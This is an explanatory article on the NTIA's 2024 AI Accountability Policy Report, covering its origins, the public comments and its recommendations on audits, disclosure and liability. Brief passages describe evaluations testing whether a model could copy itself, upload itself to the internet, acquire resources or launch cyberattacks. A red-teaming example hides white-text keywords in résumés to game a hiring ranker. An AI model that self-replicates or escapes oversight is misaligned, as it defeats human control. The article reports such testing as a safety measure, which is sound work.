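# The NTIA's 2024 AI Accountability Policy Report under Alan Davidson

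## The agency, its head and the questions it asked in 2023

The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) advises the US federal government on how to hold the companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) accountable for what their systems do. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce then headed by Alan Davidson, published it on 27 March 2024. It contains eight recommendations and draws on more than 1,400 comments that individuals, companies and other organisations had sent to the agency in 2023. Its principal author was Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor on leave from Rutgers University.

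NTIA used "accountability" to mean more than openness. The report's appendix, the *Glossary of Terms* (2024), defines it as the process of holding entities answerable for the risks and harms of the AI systems they develop or deploy. Goodman said more bluntly in a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview a month after publication, *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), that accountability exists only where choices have consequences. On that view, a company that publishes its error rates but loses nothing when they turn out to be wrong may be transparent, but it is not accountable.

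### An adviser, not a regulator

NTIA dates from 1978, and Congress wrote it into law in 1992. In *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Zhu (2022) sorted the agency's work into four areas: managing the radio spectrum that federal agencies use, administering broadband grants, advising the president on telecommunications and information policy, and research. Broadband took up much of NTIA's attention in these years. The infrastructure law of 2021 gave it over $48 billion to distribute, while its own budget for salaries and expenses in fiscal year 2022 was $50 million.

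NTIA has some binding powers, such as assigning frequencies to the federal government's own radio stations and revoking those assignments, but it has no comparable power over AI. Among the functions that Congress listed in the U.S. Code, the closest are serving as the president's principal adviser on telecommunications policies and making studies and recommendations on "the convergence of computer and communications technology". Zhu contrasted the agency with the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator to which Congress gave rule-making authority directly. Without such authority over AI developers, NTIA could not order a company to submit to an audit, fine it or take its product off the market.

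Davidson said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2023) that the goal was "to come up with recommendations", which would go to the White House and Congress. The recommendations would take effect only if someone with the power to act on them chose to do so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Department of Commerce’s NTIA Sets Sights on Developing Federal AI Accountability Policies* that the agency would propose no new obligations for the time being, though its findings might shape federal strategy.

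### Davidson and Goodman

Davidson ran NTIA as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information, a post the president fills with the Senate's consent. He had worked on internet policy for both advocacy groups and companies. According to his official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Alan Davidson*, he was associate director of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, before he opened Google's public policy office in Washington and ran the company's government relations in the Americas until 2012. He later directed the Open Technology Institute, served the Obama administration as the Commerce Department's first Director of Digital Economy, and led policy, trust and security at Mozilla. Since leaving NTIA, he has become head of government affairs at Databricks, a data and AI company, according to the company's *Alan Davidson*.

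By Goodman's account, the inquiry was her idea. Rutgers Law School announced that she was taking leave to become NTIA's Senior Advisor for Algorithmic Justice and lead its work on AI governance; Goodman (2025) dates the post to 2022–2024 in her curriculum vitae. She had been writing about AI audits for some time, and the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, cited her 2022 report *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* in its comment to NTIA. She told the Technology Policy Institute that she had watched the European Union draft its AI Act, the United Kingdom develop a policy of AI "assurance", and US states begin to require audits in certain settings. She concluded that none of these would hold anyone to account without much more infrastructure behind them, and she brought NTIA the question of what that infrastructure should be.

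Davidson dated the start of the project only roughly. At a Washington conference in February 2024, in State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Alan Davidson* (2024), he said that it had begun about 18 months earlier, "before large language models were cool". Six weeks later, in *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability* (Davidson 2024), the speech that launched the report, he said it had begun "over 18 months ago, before ChatGPT was a household name". Counting back gives August or September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Goodman also places the start before the release. So the project grew out of an older debate about software that scores and sorts people, and the chatbots arrived while it was under way.

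### The launch in Pittsburgh

Davidson announced the inquiry at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023. It was a request for comment, a notice in which an agency asks the public questions. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, on 13 April, with replies due by 12 June.

Two federal documents on trustworthy AI already existed. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, guidance built on five principles:

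- safe and effective systems
- protection against algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- a human alternative to the machine

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sister agency of NTIA in the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for organisations to find and manage the risks of their systems. A company could ignore either document without penalty, and neither settled how an outsider would know whether a company had followed it. Goodman pointed out to the Technology Policy Institute that NIST's framework gives a company a structure for assessing itself but sets no threshold of acceptable risk. NTIA wanted to work on this gap. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) described assurance as putting such principles into practice, with enough enforcement to provide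 accountability.

Davidson gave several reasons for asking. The first was that it is often hard to tell from outside whether an AI system performs as its maker claims. Davidson (2023), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*, also pointed to harms he regarded as already present: mortgage algorithms that turned down more applicants from communities of colour, hiring tools whose screening for "personality traits" violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, and deepfakes. He named no specific cases. NTIA's notice gave more evidence on this point, citing, among other research, an academic audit which found that the personality tests in some automated hiring tools could not be considered valid.

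His other reasons were that Europe and the American states were moving ahead and that Washington had a chance to act earlier than it had with social media. NTIA's part was to consider "what the law ought to say" as well as existing law. Davidson also held that good guardrails can promote innovation by showing companies what good innovation looks like. He supported this prediction mainly by analogy with financial auditing.

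### The vocabulary, applied to hiring software

Job applicants come up repeatedly in the notice and in what Goodman and others said about it, and a program that ranks them illustrates the terms. The company that builds the program is the *developer*. The employer that buys it and uses it to decide whom to interview is the *deployer*. NTIA called both "AI actors". An employer that takes a ready-made model and trains it further on its own records is partly a developer too. The applicant is neither and may not know that the software exists. When the Technology Policy Institute asked who is owed accountability, Goodman said that developers owe it to deployers, deployers owe it to users, and people such as these applicants are entitled to some of it as well.

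NTIA observed in 2023 that writers used "assessment" and "audit" in various ways, without standard definitions. Often, though, an *assessment* meant an organisation's internal review to identify risks, and an *audit* meant an external review, at one point in time, against accepted benchmarks. The developer's own staff would be doing an assessment in this sense if they went through the program before its sale and asked what could go wrong, for example whether it marks people down for a gap in employment.

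NTIA cited the four-fifths rule from US employment discrimination law as one benchmark for hiring. Under this rule of thumb, a procedure may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. If 200 men and 200 women apply and a hiring program shortlists 60 of the men and 42 of the women, the rates are 30% and 21%. Their ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold, so the program fails the test. It would have needed to shortlist 48 women to pass. An auditor can run such a test as a "black box" audit, by feeding in applications without the developer's help, or as a "white box" audit, with substantial access to the model and the company's processes. NTIA pointed to a published white box audit in which researchers checked a hiring tool's claim to satisfy the four-fifths rule. It also cited testimony on how hard the rule is to apply to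 AI.

NTIA narrowed its use of the word "audit" between its 2023 request for comment and its 2024 report. In 2023 it included internal audits, which the team that built a system could carry out itself. In the 2024 glossary it reserved the term for independent evaluations. A developer that checks its own ranking program against the four-fifths rule has therefore done an evaluation but not an audit under the 2024 definition, although the same check would have counted as an audit in 2023.

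*Certification* is a formal statement that something meets set requirements. It might apply to the ranking program, which could then be sold with a quality mark, or to the auditor who examines it, and NTIA asked about both. *Red-teaming* is a structured effort to find flaws by adversarial means. For example, a tester might hide keywords in a résumé, in white type on a white page, to see whether it jumps to the top of the list. All this work should produce *assurance*, which is justified confidence that the program operates in a trustworthy way and as claimed. The glossary adds "in context", which matters because a test on applicants for sales jobs may reveal little about how the program ranks nurses. *NTIA Launches “AI Accountability Request for Comment”* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Goodman told the Pittsburgh event that people need assurance before a system goes into use and then on an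 ongoing basis.

An audit can also mislead. Deborah Raji, an auditing researcher who spoke on the same panel, warned that hiring software can hide discriminatory elements and so pass a discrimination audit. She also thought people should first ask whether the product does what its seller claims, as Rai reports in *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel*. NTIA shared some of this worry, noting in its request that an audit with too narrow a scope may create a "false sense" of assurance, and that for some goals the right course will be not to deploy an AI system.

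### Thirty-four questions

The questions fell into six groups, under headings that NTIA chose.

| Group | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI accountability objectives | 1–8 | What audits, assessments and certifications are for, and how their goals conflict |
| Existing resources and models | 9–14 | Practices already in use, and lessons from finance, privacy and cybersecurity |
| Accountability subjects | 15–19 | Whom to examine, at what stage, and how far risk should decide |
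| Accountability inputs and transparency | 20–23 | Records, access to systems and data, and how to report results |
| Barriers to effective accountability | 24–29 | Missing laws, trade secrets, costs and a shortage of standards |
| AI accountability policies | 30–34 | What government should require, fund or encourage |

In part of question 1, NTIA asked whether accountability practices can have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. If they cannot, voluntary frameworks like NIST's are not enough on their own, and NTIA, as an advisory agency, has to recommend that somebody make rules. In question 30, it asked whether rules should be written sector by sector or apply to all sectors, and which agency should enforce a federal AI law if one were passed.

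In Question 15, NTIA asked where scrutiny should fall along the chain from developer to deployer. A developer may train a tool on a customer's data without knowing how the customer collected it, and the customer may use the tool in ways the developer never intended. Question 22 covered the resulting "data voids", with hiring software as the example. An employer that has just installed a custom-built tool has no past results to audit. If other firms already use the same tool, the vendor may have the relevant data when the employer being audited does not. The vendor may also have limited what it collects to protect applicants' privacy, in which case a duty to audit for bias conflicts with a duty to collect little data.

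NTIA also sought objections to its own project. It asked in question 7 whether accountability mechanisms might hinder the development of trustworthy AI or unduly harm American developers' competitiveness, and in question 28 what audits cost and who should pay for them.

Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute that the project took the concerns about AI as given from the existing literature and asked mostly technical questions, such as whether there were enough auditors. Only one of the 34 questions, question 5, mentions generative AI by name. In it, NTIA asked how accountability mechanisms could inform people about tools like ChatGPT once other companies had built them into their products.

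### Between the request and the report

NTIA took eleven months to publish its answer, and the administration acted in the meantime. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that leading AI companies had voluntarily committed, among other things, to red-team their models, share information with one another and with government, and encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Eight more companies joined in September. In the introduction to its report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA acknowledged that these commitments addressed some of the issues it had asked about.

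On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which gave federal agencies a wide range of AI tasks. NTIA's accountability inquiry was already more than a year old and did not come from the order. The order gave NTIA a separate assignment, a report due in July 2024 on AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are widely available. But Goodman and her colleagues drew on the order in the accountability report, taking their definition of red-teaming from it and tying several of their recommendations to work it had already required.

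## What the commenters wanted and where they disagreed

After the inquiry closed in June 2023, NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments. Goodman later reported that about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations sent about 48% of the organisational comments, advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%. A few public officials also commented.

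An outside count by the AI company Imbue, in *Where are the good policy ideas?*, came close to these figures. It found 1,262 individuals and 186 organisations (83 companies and industry groups, 76 non-profits and 27 academic groups). Imbue had also submitted a comment, so its opinions on the other comments are those of a participant.

### What the individuals wrote

About 47% of individual commenters, or nearly 600 people, objected that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, or without paying or crediting them. This was the most common complaint among individuals, and it had little to do with audits. Some wanted a rule letting developers use a work only if its owner opts in. Others feared that criminals would exploit AI, or doubted the credibility of the people building it and making policy on it. Goodman took no position on the copyright dispute,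 which the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already examining.

The 47% covers only people who chose to write to a federal agency during a 60-day window, not a representative sample of the country. Artists and writers had a strong reason to comment in 2023, while a job applicant silently rejected by a program may not have known there was anything to write about. Goodman cited a separate Pew Research Center report on the mood of the wider public. The counts also don't weight comments by effort or influence, so a one-page note from the head of a start-up and a 33-page submission from Google each count as one comment.

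The comments are most useful as evidence of the arguments in circulation and of what companies and advocacy groups were willing to defend in public. They predate the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, and some of the companies later changed or sharpened their positions.

### Where most of them agreed

Goodman described the points of agreement as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments", so they are her reading of the comments rather than a tally. She did report that more than 90% of the organisations noted that data protection matters to trustworthy AI. Several business groups wanted a federal privacy law, partly so that companies would not have to comply with a different law in each state. NTIA also supported such a law, and pointed out that audits and disclosures can expose personal data.

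Commenters also generally accepted that obligations should grow with risk, which was easier to agree on because the principle leaves open how to measure risk. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association wanted auditors to focus on uses such as hiring, lending, insurance underwriting and school admissions. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) put more weight on what a model can do. Evaluators might test whether it can shift the beliefs of a varied group of people, upload itself to the internet and earn money, or launch a cyberattack. A simple program that ranks job applicants would get close scrutiny under the financial association's approach but very little under these tests, and the reverse would be true of a powerful general-purpose model not yet in use. NTIA accepted both grounds for extra scrutiny.

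Imbue opposed risk-based regulation altogether, arguing that it relies on companies' internal assessments at the expense of lawsuits and individual rights. By Imbue's count, 20 companies used the exact phrase "risk-based", and it was the only one of them to oppose the approach. It said that holding companies accountable for the consequences of what they build restrains them more than an audit requirement does.

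Commenters widely supported more standard information about AI systems. The accounting firm EY wrote in its *Comment Letter* that no generally accepted accountability mechanism or disclosure regime yet existed. Developers offered parts of such a regime. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) described the company's "system cards", which document a system's behaviour, risks and safeguards. Microsoft suggested a public registry of high-risk systems, according to Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*.

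Most commenters saw a larger role for the federal government, but they disagreed about which part of it. Google and its research arm Google DeepMind proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which each sector's regulators oversee AI with guidance from a central body such as NIST. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* quotes Google contrasting this model with a "Department of AI". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued that AI will affect so many sectors that each needs regulators who understand it, according to Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*. One weakness of the model, as the Washington Examiner pointed out, is that NIST cannot enforce anything unless Congress gives it the power.

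Microsoft wanted a new regulator. The Examiner said OpenAI did too, but OpenAI's submission to NTIA did not ask for one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing agency in May. Consumer Reports preferred the Federal Trade Commission. Goodman concluded that government needed cross-sector expertise, but left open whether it should be in existing agencies or new ones.

### Should audits be mandatory?

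The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labour unions, advocated mandatory audits. Data & Society, a research institute, wanted a mandatory accountability framework. In its *NTIA Request for Comment*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, called for compulsory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. It argued that accountability practices achieve nothing meaningful without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies, an issue NTIA had raised in its first question.

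Imbue quotes Neil Richards, Woodrow Hartzog and Jordan Francis, legal scholars at the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis, who were more sceptical of audits themselves. They granted that audits might create some trust, but saw no guarantee that this trust would be reliable unless strong consumer and civil rights law supported it.

The main business associations wanted to keep the process voluntary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a flexible framework developed through a "transparent, voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder process". The Business Roundtable (2023), which represents more than 200 chief executives, wanted policymakers to reward companies' good-faith efforts and encourage their internal teams to assess their own systems. Writing for the American Legislative Exchange Council, Morabito (2023) also recommended voluntary codes and industry-driven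 standards in *A Free-Market Roadmap to Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that they adapt better to new problems.

Individual companies gave more specific reasons, some of which Imbue collected. ADP, which sells payroll software, argued that the field was young, that formal requirements might soon be outdated, and that laws against discrimination already applied to AI. Johnson & Johnson preferred "find-and-fix" to "find-and-fine". A company that expects a penalty for every fault its audit uncovers has a reason not to look hard. Anthropic suggested that carefully designed liability rules could instead punish companies that do not adequately evaluate their systems and disclose the risks.

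Among leading developers, Anthropic went furthest towards compulsory testing. It asked government to mandate red-teaming by outsiders before the release of advanced systems, either through a body such as NIST or by giving researchers access. But it said that because nearly all the people skilled at this work were inside private AI labs, government should build up good outside red-teaming before making it a precondition for release.

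OpenAI wanted voluntary commitments in the short term and binding rules later for a small class of models. In its submission, it favoured voluntary commitments on testing before release, tracing the origin of content, and trust and safety, which it described as steps that companies could take "even before new laws are fully implemented". It also supported licences for future models, under which a developer might have to assess risks before release. Goodman nevertheless listed OpenAI among those who thought voluntary commitments would suffice.

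#### Cost, access and independence

Good tests take a lot of work to make. Anthropic gave the example of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test a model for social bias. Seven doctoral students and a professor built it over six months, which took about two and a half person-years of work, and developers still had to write their own software to run it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is harder. Since November 2022 Anthropic had been working with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to find out whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and the project took up a good deal of the company's staff time.

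An auditor also needs more access than a customer has. Anthropic argued that auditors must be able to train a model themselves, because a model that fails at a task may succeed after further training on examples of it. Handing over the model's weights would allow this but also make theft more likely. The company was therefore building an interface through which the Alignment Research Center could train the model without seeing the weights.

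Small companies worried about the burden for a different reason. Torres reports that Luis Barrera, head of the start-up Splyt, told NTIA that heavy regulation slows small firms down and that penalties hit them hard. Nobody in this exchange said what a typical audit costs, though NTIA had asked. NTIA mostly proposed public support for auditing, including test data, computing power, training for evaluators, and prizes for finding flaws. This would lower the cost of audits, but it doesn't settle how much of the remaining cost a small developer should pay.

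Advocacy groups also warned about the cost to small firms, as part of a broader attack on auditing. In August 2023, two months after the comment deadline, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a framework that Goodman cites alongside the comments. They argued that complex regimes built mainly on auditing "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They especially criticized audits that a company does itself or buys from a contractor. Large companies can afford a compliance department and influence what counts as passing.

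The developers' own submissions partly support this. OpenAI chose its own outside testers and admitted that how to select assessors with the right expertise and incentives needed more work. Anthropic wrote that auditors still relied heavily on people who worked at the labs, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. It proposed that auditors and companies temporarily exchange staff. That might teach auditors what they need to know, but it could also bring them closer to the companies they examine, and Anthropic conceded that such exchanges would need safeguards.

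NTIA took a middle position on whether to require independent evaluation. Goodman wrote that such evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems, and the report recommends that agencies require it for high-risk systems "as needed". That is less than the AFL-CIO wanted and more than the Chamber did. On independence, NTIA called for standards for auditors and openness about their methods. It only partly met the advocacy groups' objection. It agreed that disclosure and evaluation do not create accountability without consequences, but it kept audits near the centre of its plan.

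### A licence for the most capable models

Some commenters wanted government to control the most powerful models more directly. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would need a licence to create such a model. Certification would come later, as a check on the developer and its finished model before release.

OpenAI supported "registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Foundation models are general-purpose models on which others can build many applications. A developer could need a licence to create one likely to be more capable than any model already shown to be safe. It would then have to assess the risks and adopt strong security before release. The company compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It added that government might also license providers of computing power,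 which would make the rules easier to enforce.

Microsoft similarly recommended licensing requirements for foundation models and for infrastructure providers in its submission, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. It had already made the proposal in May, when it wanted licences to cover the data centres that train and run highly capable models, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). The company still supported licensing after the comment period. Its September statement, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), backed a proposal by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley for licensing under an independent oversight body.

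The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, proposed certifying a frontier developer's information security, its safety culture and the technical safety of its model before the model is released.

Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their national government before starting them, but it did not ask for a licensing requirement. It suggested a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, counting all the arithmetic used in training. The registration could include the model's size and type, the expected completion date, a safety plan and the procedure for halting the run. In the same document, the company warned against regulating by computing power, which it considered a poor proxy for danger, but defended the threshold as a stopgap until better tests of capability existed. It also proposed that, once government had set a risk threshold, a developer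 whose model exceeded it without sufficient safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

Google DeepMind's position on licensing is less clear. Wei, Moulange and colleagues compared the public statements of three leading developers in 2023 in *Lab Statements on AI Governance*. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic supported licensing or registration, but a nine-hour search turned up no statement either way from Google. They did find, from its comment to NTIA, that Google DeepMind supported independent evaluation before release. Torres reports that Google's submission called for independent risk assessments of high-risk systems and asked that new rules not hinder established products such as Search, Gmail and Maps.

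According to the Washington Examiner, free-market advocates and some in the industry feared that licensing would protect the companies asking for it and hold back open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a licensing agency would probably favor large or well-financed firms, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft calls for new agency to oversee*.

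OpenAI tried to meet this objection by limiting the proposal to the most capable models, so that everyone else could "fairly compete and innovate". That would exempt a small company building an ordinary application, but it would do less for a newcomer trying to challenge the leaders, who would need a model capable enough to be covered. Whether the added safety is worth this loss of competition depends largely on how dangerous the next models would be, and in 2023 neither side had tests that could measure that.

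The report supports mandatory certification before release in some circumstances, but NTIA did not adopt a general licensing scheme. Goodman wrote that some models should not go into use until someone independent has evaluated them, and she noted that some sectors already worked this way.

### Developer or deployer?

If a hiring program discriminates, the company that built it and the employer that used it can each blame the other. Anthropic argued against placing all the liability on developers, since they cannot reasonably predict or control every use of a general-purpose model. It wanted responsibility to depend on how far a customer had altered the model, how carefully the parties had vetted customers and users, and the final use. By that standard, an employer that retrained a ranking program on its own biased records would be more responsible than one that used it as sold. As a developer,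 Anthropic had an interest in this argument, though it had also accepted penalties for developers that failed to test and disclose.

Salesforce, which sells business software, likewise wanted rules to assign responsibility according to each party's role, as Torres reports. The Center for Data Innovation went further, urging regulators to focus on deployers, who in its view make the most important decisions about a system's effects on society. The Center for Democracy and Technology, where Davidson once worked, warned that testing before deployment may not capture how a system behaves in a particular setting. This is a reason to keep checking how the employer uses the program, but not to excuse its developer. Other commenters argued that developers know things about their models that nobody further down the supply chain can find out.

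Senator Richard Durbin, writing for the Senate Judiciary Committee, was more concerned that someone be liable at all. In his letter, which Imbue quotes, he called for state and federal civil liability where AI causes harm. He suggested that some cases might warrant strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and he opposed any effort to exempt those who develop, deploy or use AI from liability.

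Goodman concluded that developers and deployers must share the duty to provide information and allow evaluation. Developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers should report back on changes they make and the effects they see. She left how to divide legal liability for further work, and NTIA recommended that federal agencies take it up with the parties involved.

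## What the report recommended in March 2024, and why

Goodman built the report around what she called the AI accountability chain. Information about a system lets outsiders evaluate it, and their findings give courts, regulators and customers grounds to act against the company responsible. Most of the report is about the information and the evaluations, which she called "accountability inputs".

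Goodman wrote, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." Disclosure starts to matter when regulators can use the information to enforce rules, injured people can use it to sue, or customers can use it to choose another product. Whether they can depends on the law and the market.

As an example of how the chain would work, suppose the developer of the program that ranks job applicants advertises that the program satisfies the four-fifths rule, and a hospital buys it to shortlist nurses.

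### Information

Some of the information comes from companies that publish it, and some from outsiders who get access to a system and examine it themselves. For published information, Goodman described four formats:

- A *datasheet* describes the data used to train a model, including how the developer collected it and what it is suitable for.
- A *model card* covers a single model: its intended uses, the misuses its developer can foresee, and its performance for different groups of people.
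- A *system card* covers a whole product, which may combine several models, and explains how it performs a task.
- A *"nutrition label"* gives the most important facts in a short, standard form, like the label on a packet of food.

Many developers already published such documents, but the contents varied widely. Meta's model card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source. For the next version, Llama 2, Meta said only that it had used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had assembled the training data. Goodman objected that readers could not easily compare models or tell whether a company was withholding information or did not have it. She wanted standard formats, with a plain-language version for the public and more detail for experts.

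The hospital needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. If the developer trained the program on sales staff's records, the documents should make that clear. Applicants should also know that software is ranking them, and New York City already required employers to tell them.

How much access outsiders need depends on what they are testing. Black box access may be enough to test for discrimination, but testing what a malicious user could do with a powerful model may require far more. Any access carries risks. A researcher may face a copyright or contract claim, the developer may lose trade secrets, and the auditor of a hiring program may have to handle applicants' personal data. Goodman recommended research into tools that allow access while protecting the data. Some commenters wanted a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who test systems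 in good faith. Goodman thought the idea deserved thorough examination but did not recommend it.

### Evaluation

An auditor can check whether a developer's claims are true or whether a system meets criteria set by someone else. Checking claims is easier, because the answer is more often yes or no and consumer protection law already penalises false advertising. But a developer that promises very little will pass easily. Goodman therefore recommended that audits also apply substantive criteria, whatever the developer has claimed. She proposed five areas of inquiry, which she called "by no means exhaustive".

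| Area | What the auditor asks | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Does the system do what its maker says, in the setting where it is used? | Does the program satisfy the four-fifths rule on applicants for nursing jobs? |
| Risk | Are the remaining risks acceptable for everyone affected? | Does it mark down people with disabilities or gaps in employment? |
| Data quality | Is the data sound, relevant and broad enough? | Did the developer train it on nurses or on sales staff? |
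| Process controls | Does the company monitor the system, consult the people it affects and have someone independent of the project review it? | Who checks the shortlists, and can that person stop the hospital using the program? |
| Communication | Are the records and disclosures good enough for people to question the results? | Can a rejected applicant find out that software ranked her, and on what basis? |

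If the auditor finds that the program fails the four-fifths rule on nursing applicants, the developer's claim is false at this hospital. It may still have been true of the sales applicants on whom the developer tested the program. The auditor's work on data quality might explain the difference.

The question about risk is harder, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards often describe how to measure a risk without setting a limit, so Goodman concluded that law or regulation would have to set one. Standards also take a long time to develop, usually about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and NTIA calculated that buying the ones commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. Until better standards existed, Goodman wanted auditors to publish their methods and their criteria for independence so that others could judge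 the audits.

Goodman also saw a use for companies' self-assessments. A developer knows its system well and has easy access to it, and its staff may be more candid if the results stay private. But they may also be too forgiving, so she wanted independent evaluation as well. Few people are able to do that work. Strict independence rules would exclude many of them, while looser rules would make their audits less trustworthy. Goodman hoped that training and certifying more auditors would ease the shortage, though she recognised that overly strict certification could also limit their number.

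### Consequences

Once the hospital's auditor has reported, several parties could act under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue the developer for a deceptive claim, as it had done with companies that exaggerated what their algorithms could do. In some cases involving unlawfully obtained data, it had also required companies to destroy the algorithms they built with that data. Rejected applicants might bring a discrimination claim against the hospital, although failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself prove that the hospital broke the law. The hospital could also stop using the program, and other employers that read the audit could decide not to buy it.

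The audit matters most to the applicants. As Goodman pointed out, people harmed by AI often have trouble proving it, or even recognising that a system was involved. An audit could give the applicants evidence, but not if the hospital keeps the findings to itself.

Goodman also considered rewarding trustworthy AI systems by certifying them, and pointed to Energy Star, a voluntary federal label for energy-efficient products, as a model. Buyers could then favour certified systems without studying a technical report.

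Goodman left open how to divide legal liability between developer and deployer, whether a victim should have to prove fault, whether existing laws were sufficient, and whether auditors should answer to the public as well as to their clients for faulty audits. NTIA proposed no liability rule, but recommended that the government convene legal experts and affected communities, with further study to follow. Goodman expected courts to develop the standards case by case, and Congress and state legislatures to define new forms of liability.

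This makes liability the least developed part of the plan, even though Goodman argued that disclosure was not enough because accountability needs consequences. She had some reason for restraint, since an advisory agency could not settle questions that belonged to courts and legislatures, and regulators could already use their existing powers. Still, developers could learn much more from the report about what to disclose than about what they might have to pay.

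### The eight recommendations

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) divides its recommendations into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. Nearly all of them are addressed to federal agencies.

| Group | Recommendation | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Audits and auditors | Work with outside parties on guidelines for audits and for certifying auditors |
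| Guidance | 2. Disclosure and access | Improve and standardise what companies disclose |
| Guidance | 3. Liability | Recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI and, as needed, supplement them |
| Support | 4. People and tools | Invest in test data, computing power, access tools, skilled staff and international standards |
| Support | 5. Research | Fund work on testing, on safe access to systems and on tracing the origin of content |
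| Regulatory requirements | 6. Independent evaluations | Require evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed" |
| Regulatory requirements | 7. Cross-sector capacity | Build expertise that serves regulators in every sector, and keep national registries |
| Regulatory requirements | 8. Contracting | Require suppliers, contractors and grantees to manage their AI soundly |

The recommendations support one another. An agency that orders an audit needs guidelines for it, and the auditor needs test data and computing power. But NTIA told policymakers they could also take up each recommendation separately. This was practical because some of the work could begin at once, while other parts needed Congress to act. Better disclosure standards, for example, did not require a new law, though NTIA thought one could speed them up.

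Goodman wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, a new body at NIST for research on testing AI. She also wanted Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared service that would give researchers computing power, data and testing tools. The National Science Foundation had already started a pilot of the service under Executive Order 14110. NTIA did not say how much money either should receive. It mentioned fees paid by AI companies as another possible source of funding but took no position on them.

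The seventh recommendation included three national registries. One would list high-risk uses of AI, another would collect incident reports, and the third would hold audits that could be made public. Goodman wanted the incident database to cover more than actual harm, since a system can be unsafe before anyone gets hurt. She compared it with the Federal Aviation Administration's system for reporting safety incidents. With these registries, another hospital could look up the hiring program before buying it.

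Registries only work if people report to them, and Goodman acknowledged that companies might need incentives or a legal duty to report. She also saw a risk of too many reports if the government did not define an incident carefully. And a public registry could reveal a system's weaknesses to people who wanted to exploit them.

The contracting recommendation relied on the government's power as a customer. Companies that wanted federal money would have to adopt sound practices, and NTIA hoped that these would spread to the rest of the economy. But the requirement would cover only AI used in connection with the contract or grant. A hospital with a federal research grant might have to meet it for AI used in the research but not for AI used to shortlist nurses.

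### How firm was the call for audits?

Davidson launched the report at Yale Law School on 27 March 2024. In his speech, he said that government "ought to require independent audits" of the AI systems that pose the greatest risk, and gave as examples systems with a direct effect on people's health or physical safety. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) wrote that federal agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk systems.

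The recommendation itself is weaker. NTIA advised agencies to "require as needed independent evaluations" and said that high-risk systems should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances". "As needed" leaves the decision to each agency. "Evaluations" is also broader than "audits", so an agency might choose red-teaming instead.

The version of the recommendation in Davidson's speech was firmer than the written one but seemed to cover fewer systems. The written recommendation applies to systems with a high risk of harming people's rights or safety, which could include a program that discriminates against job applicants. The speech gave no examples like that, so someone who heard only the speech might have expected a strict rule for medical or industrial systems.

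The wording also varies within the report. In her chapter on evaluations, Goodman wrote that NTIA recommended requiring audits for designated high-risk systems, "regulatory authority permitting". That condition reflects a legal limit, since some agencies could already order evaluations and others would need new powers. In the final chapter she added a practical limit, writing that requiring audits of every high-risk system "may not currently be feasible" because the auditing field was still immature, and that some requirements might have to wait.

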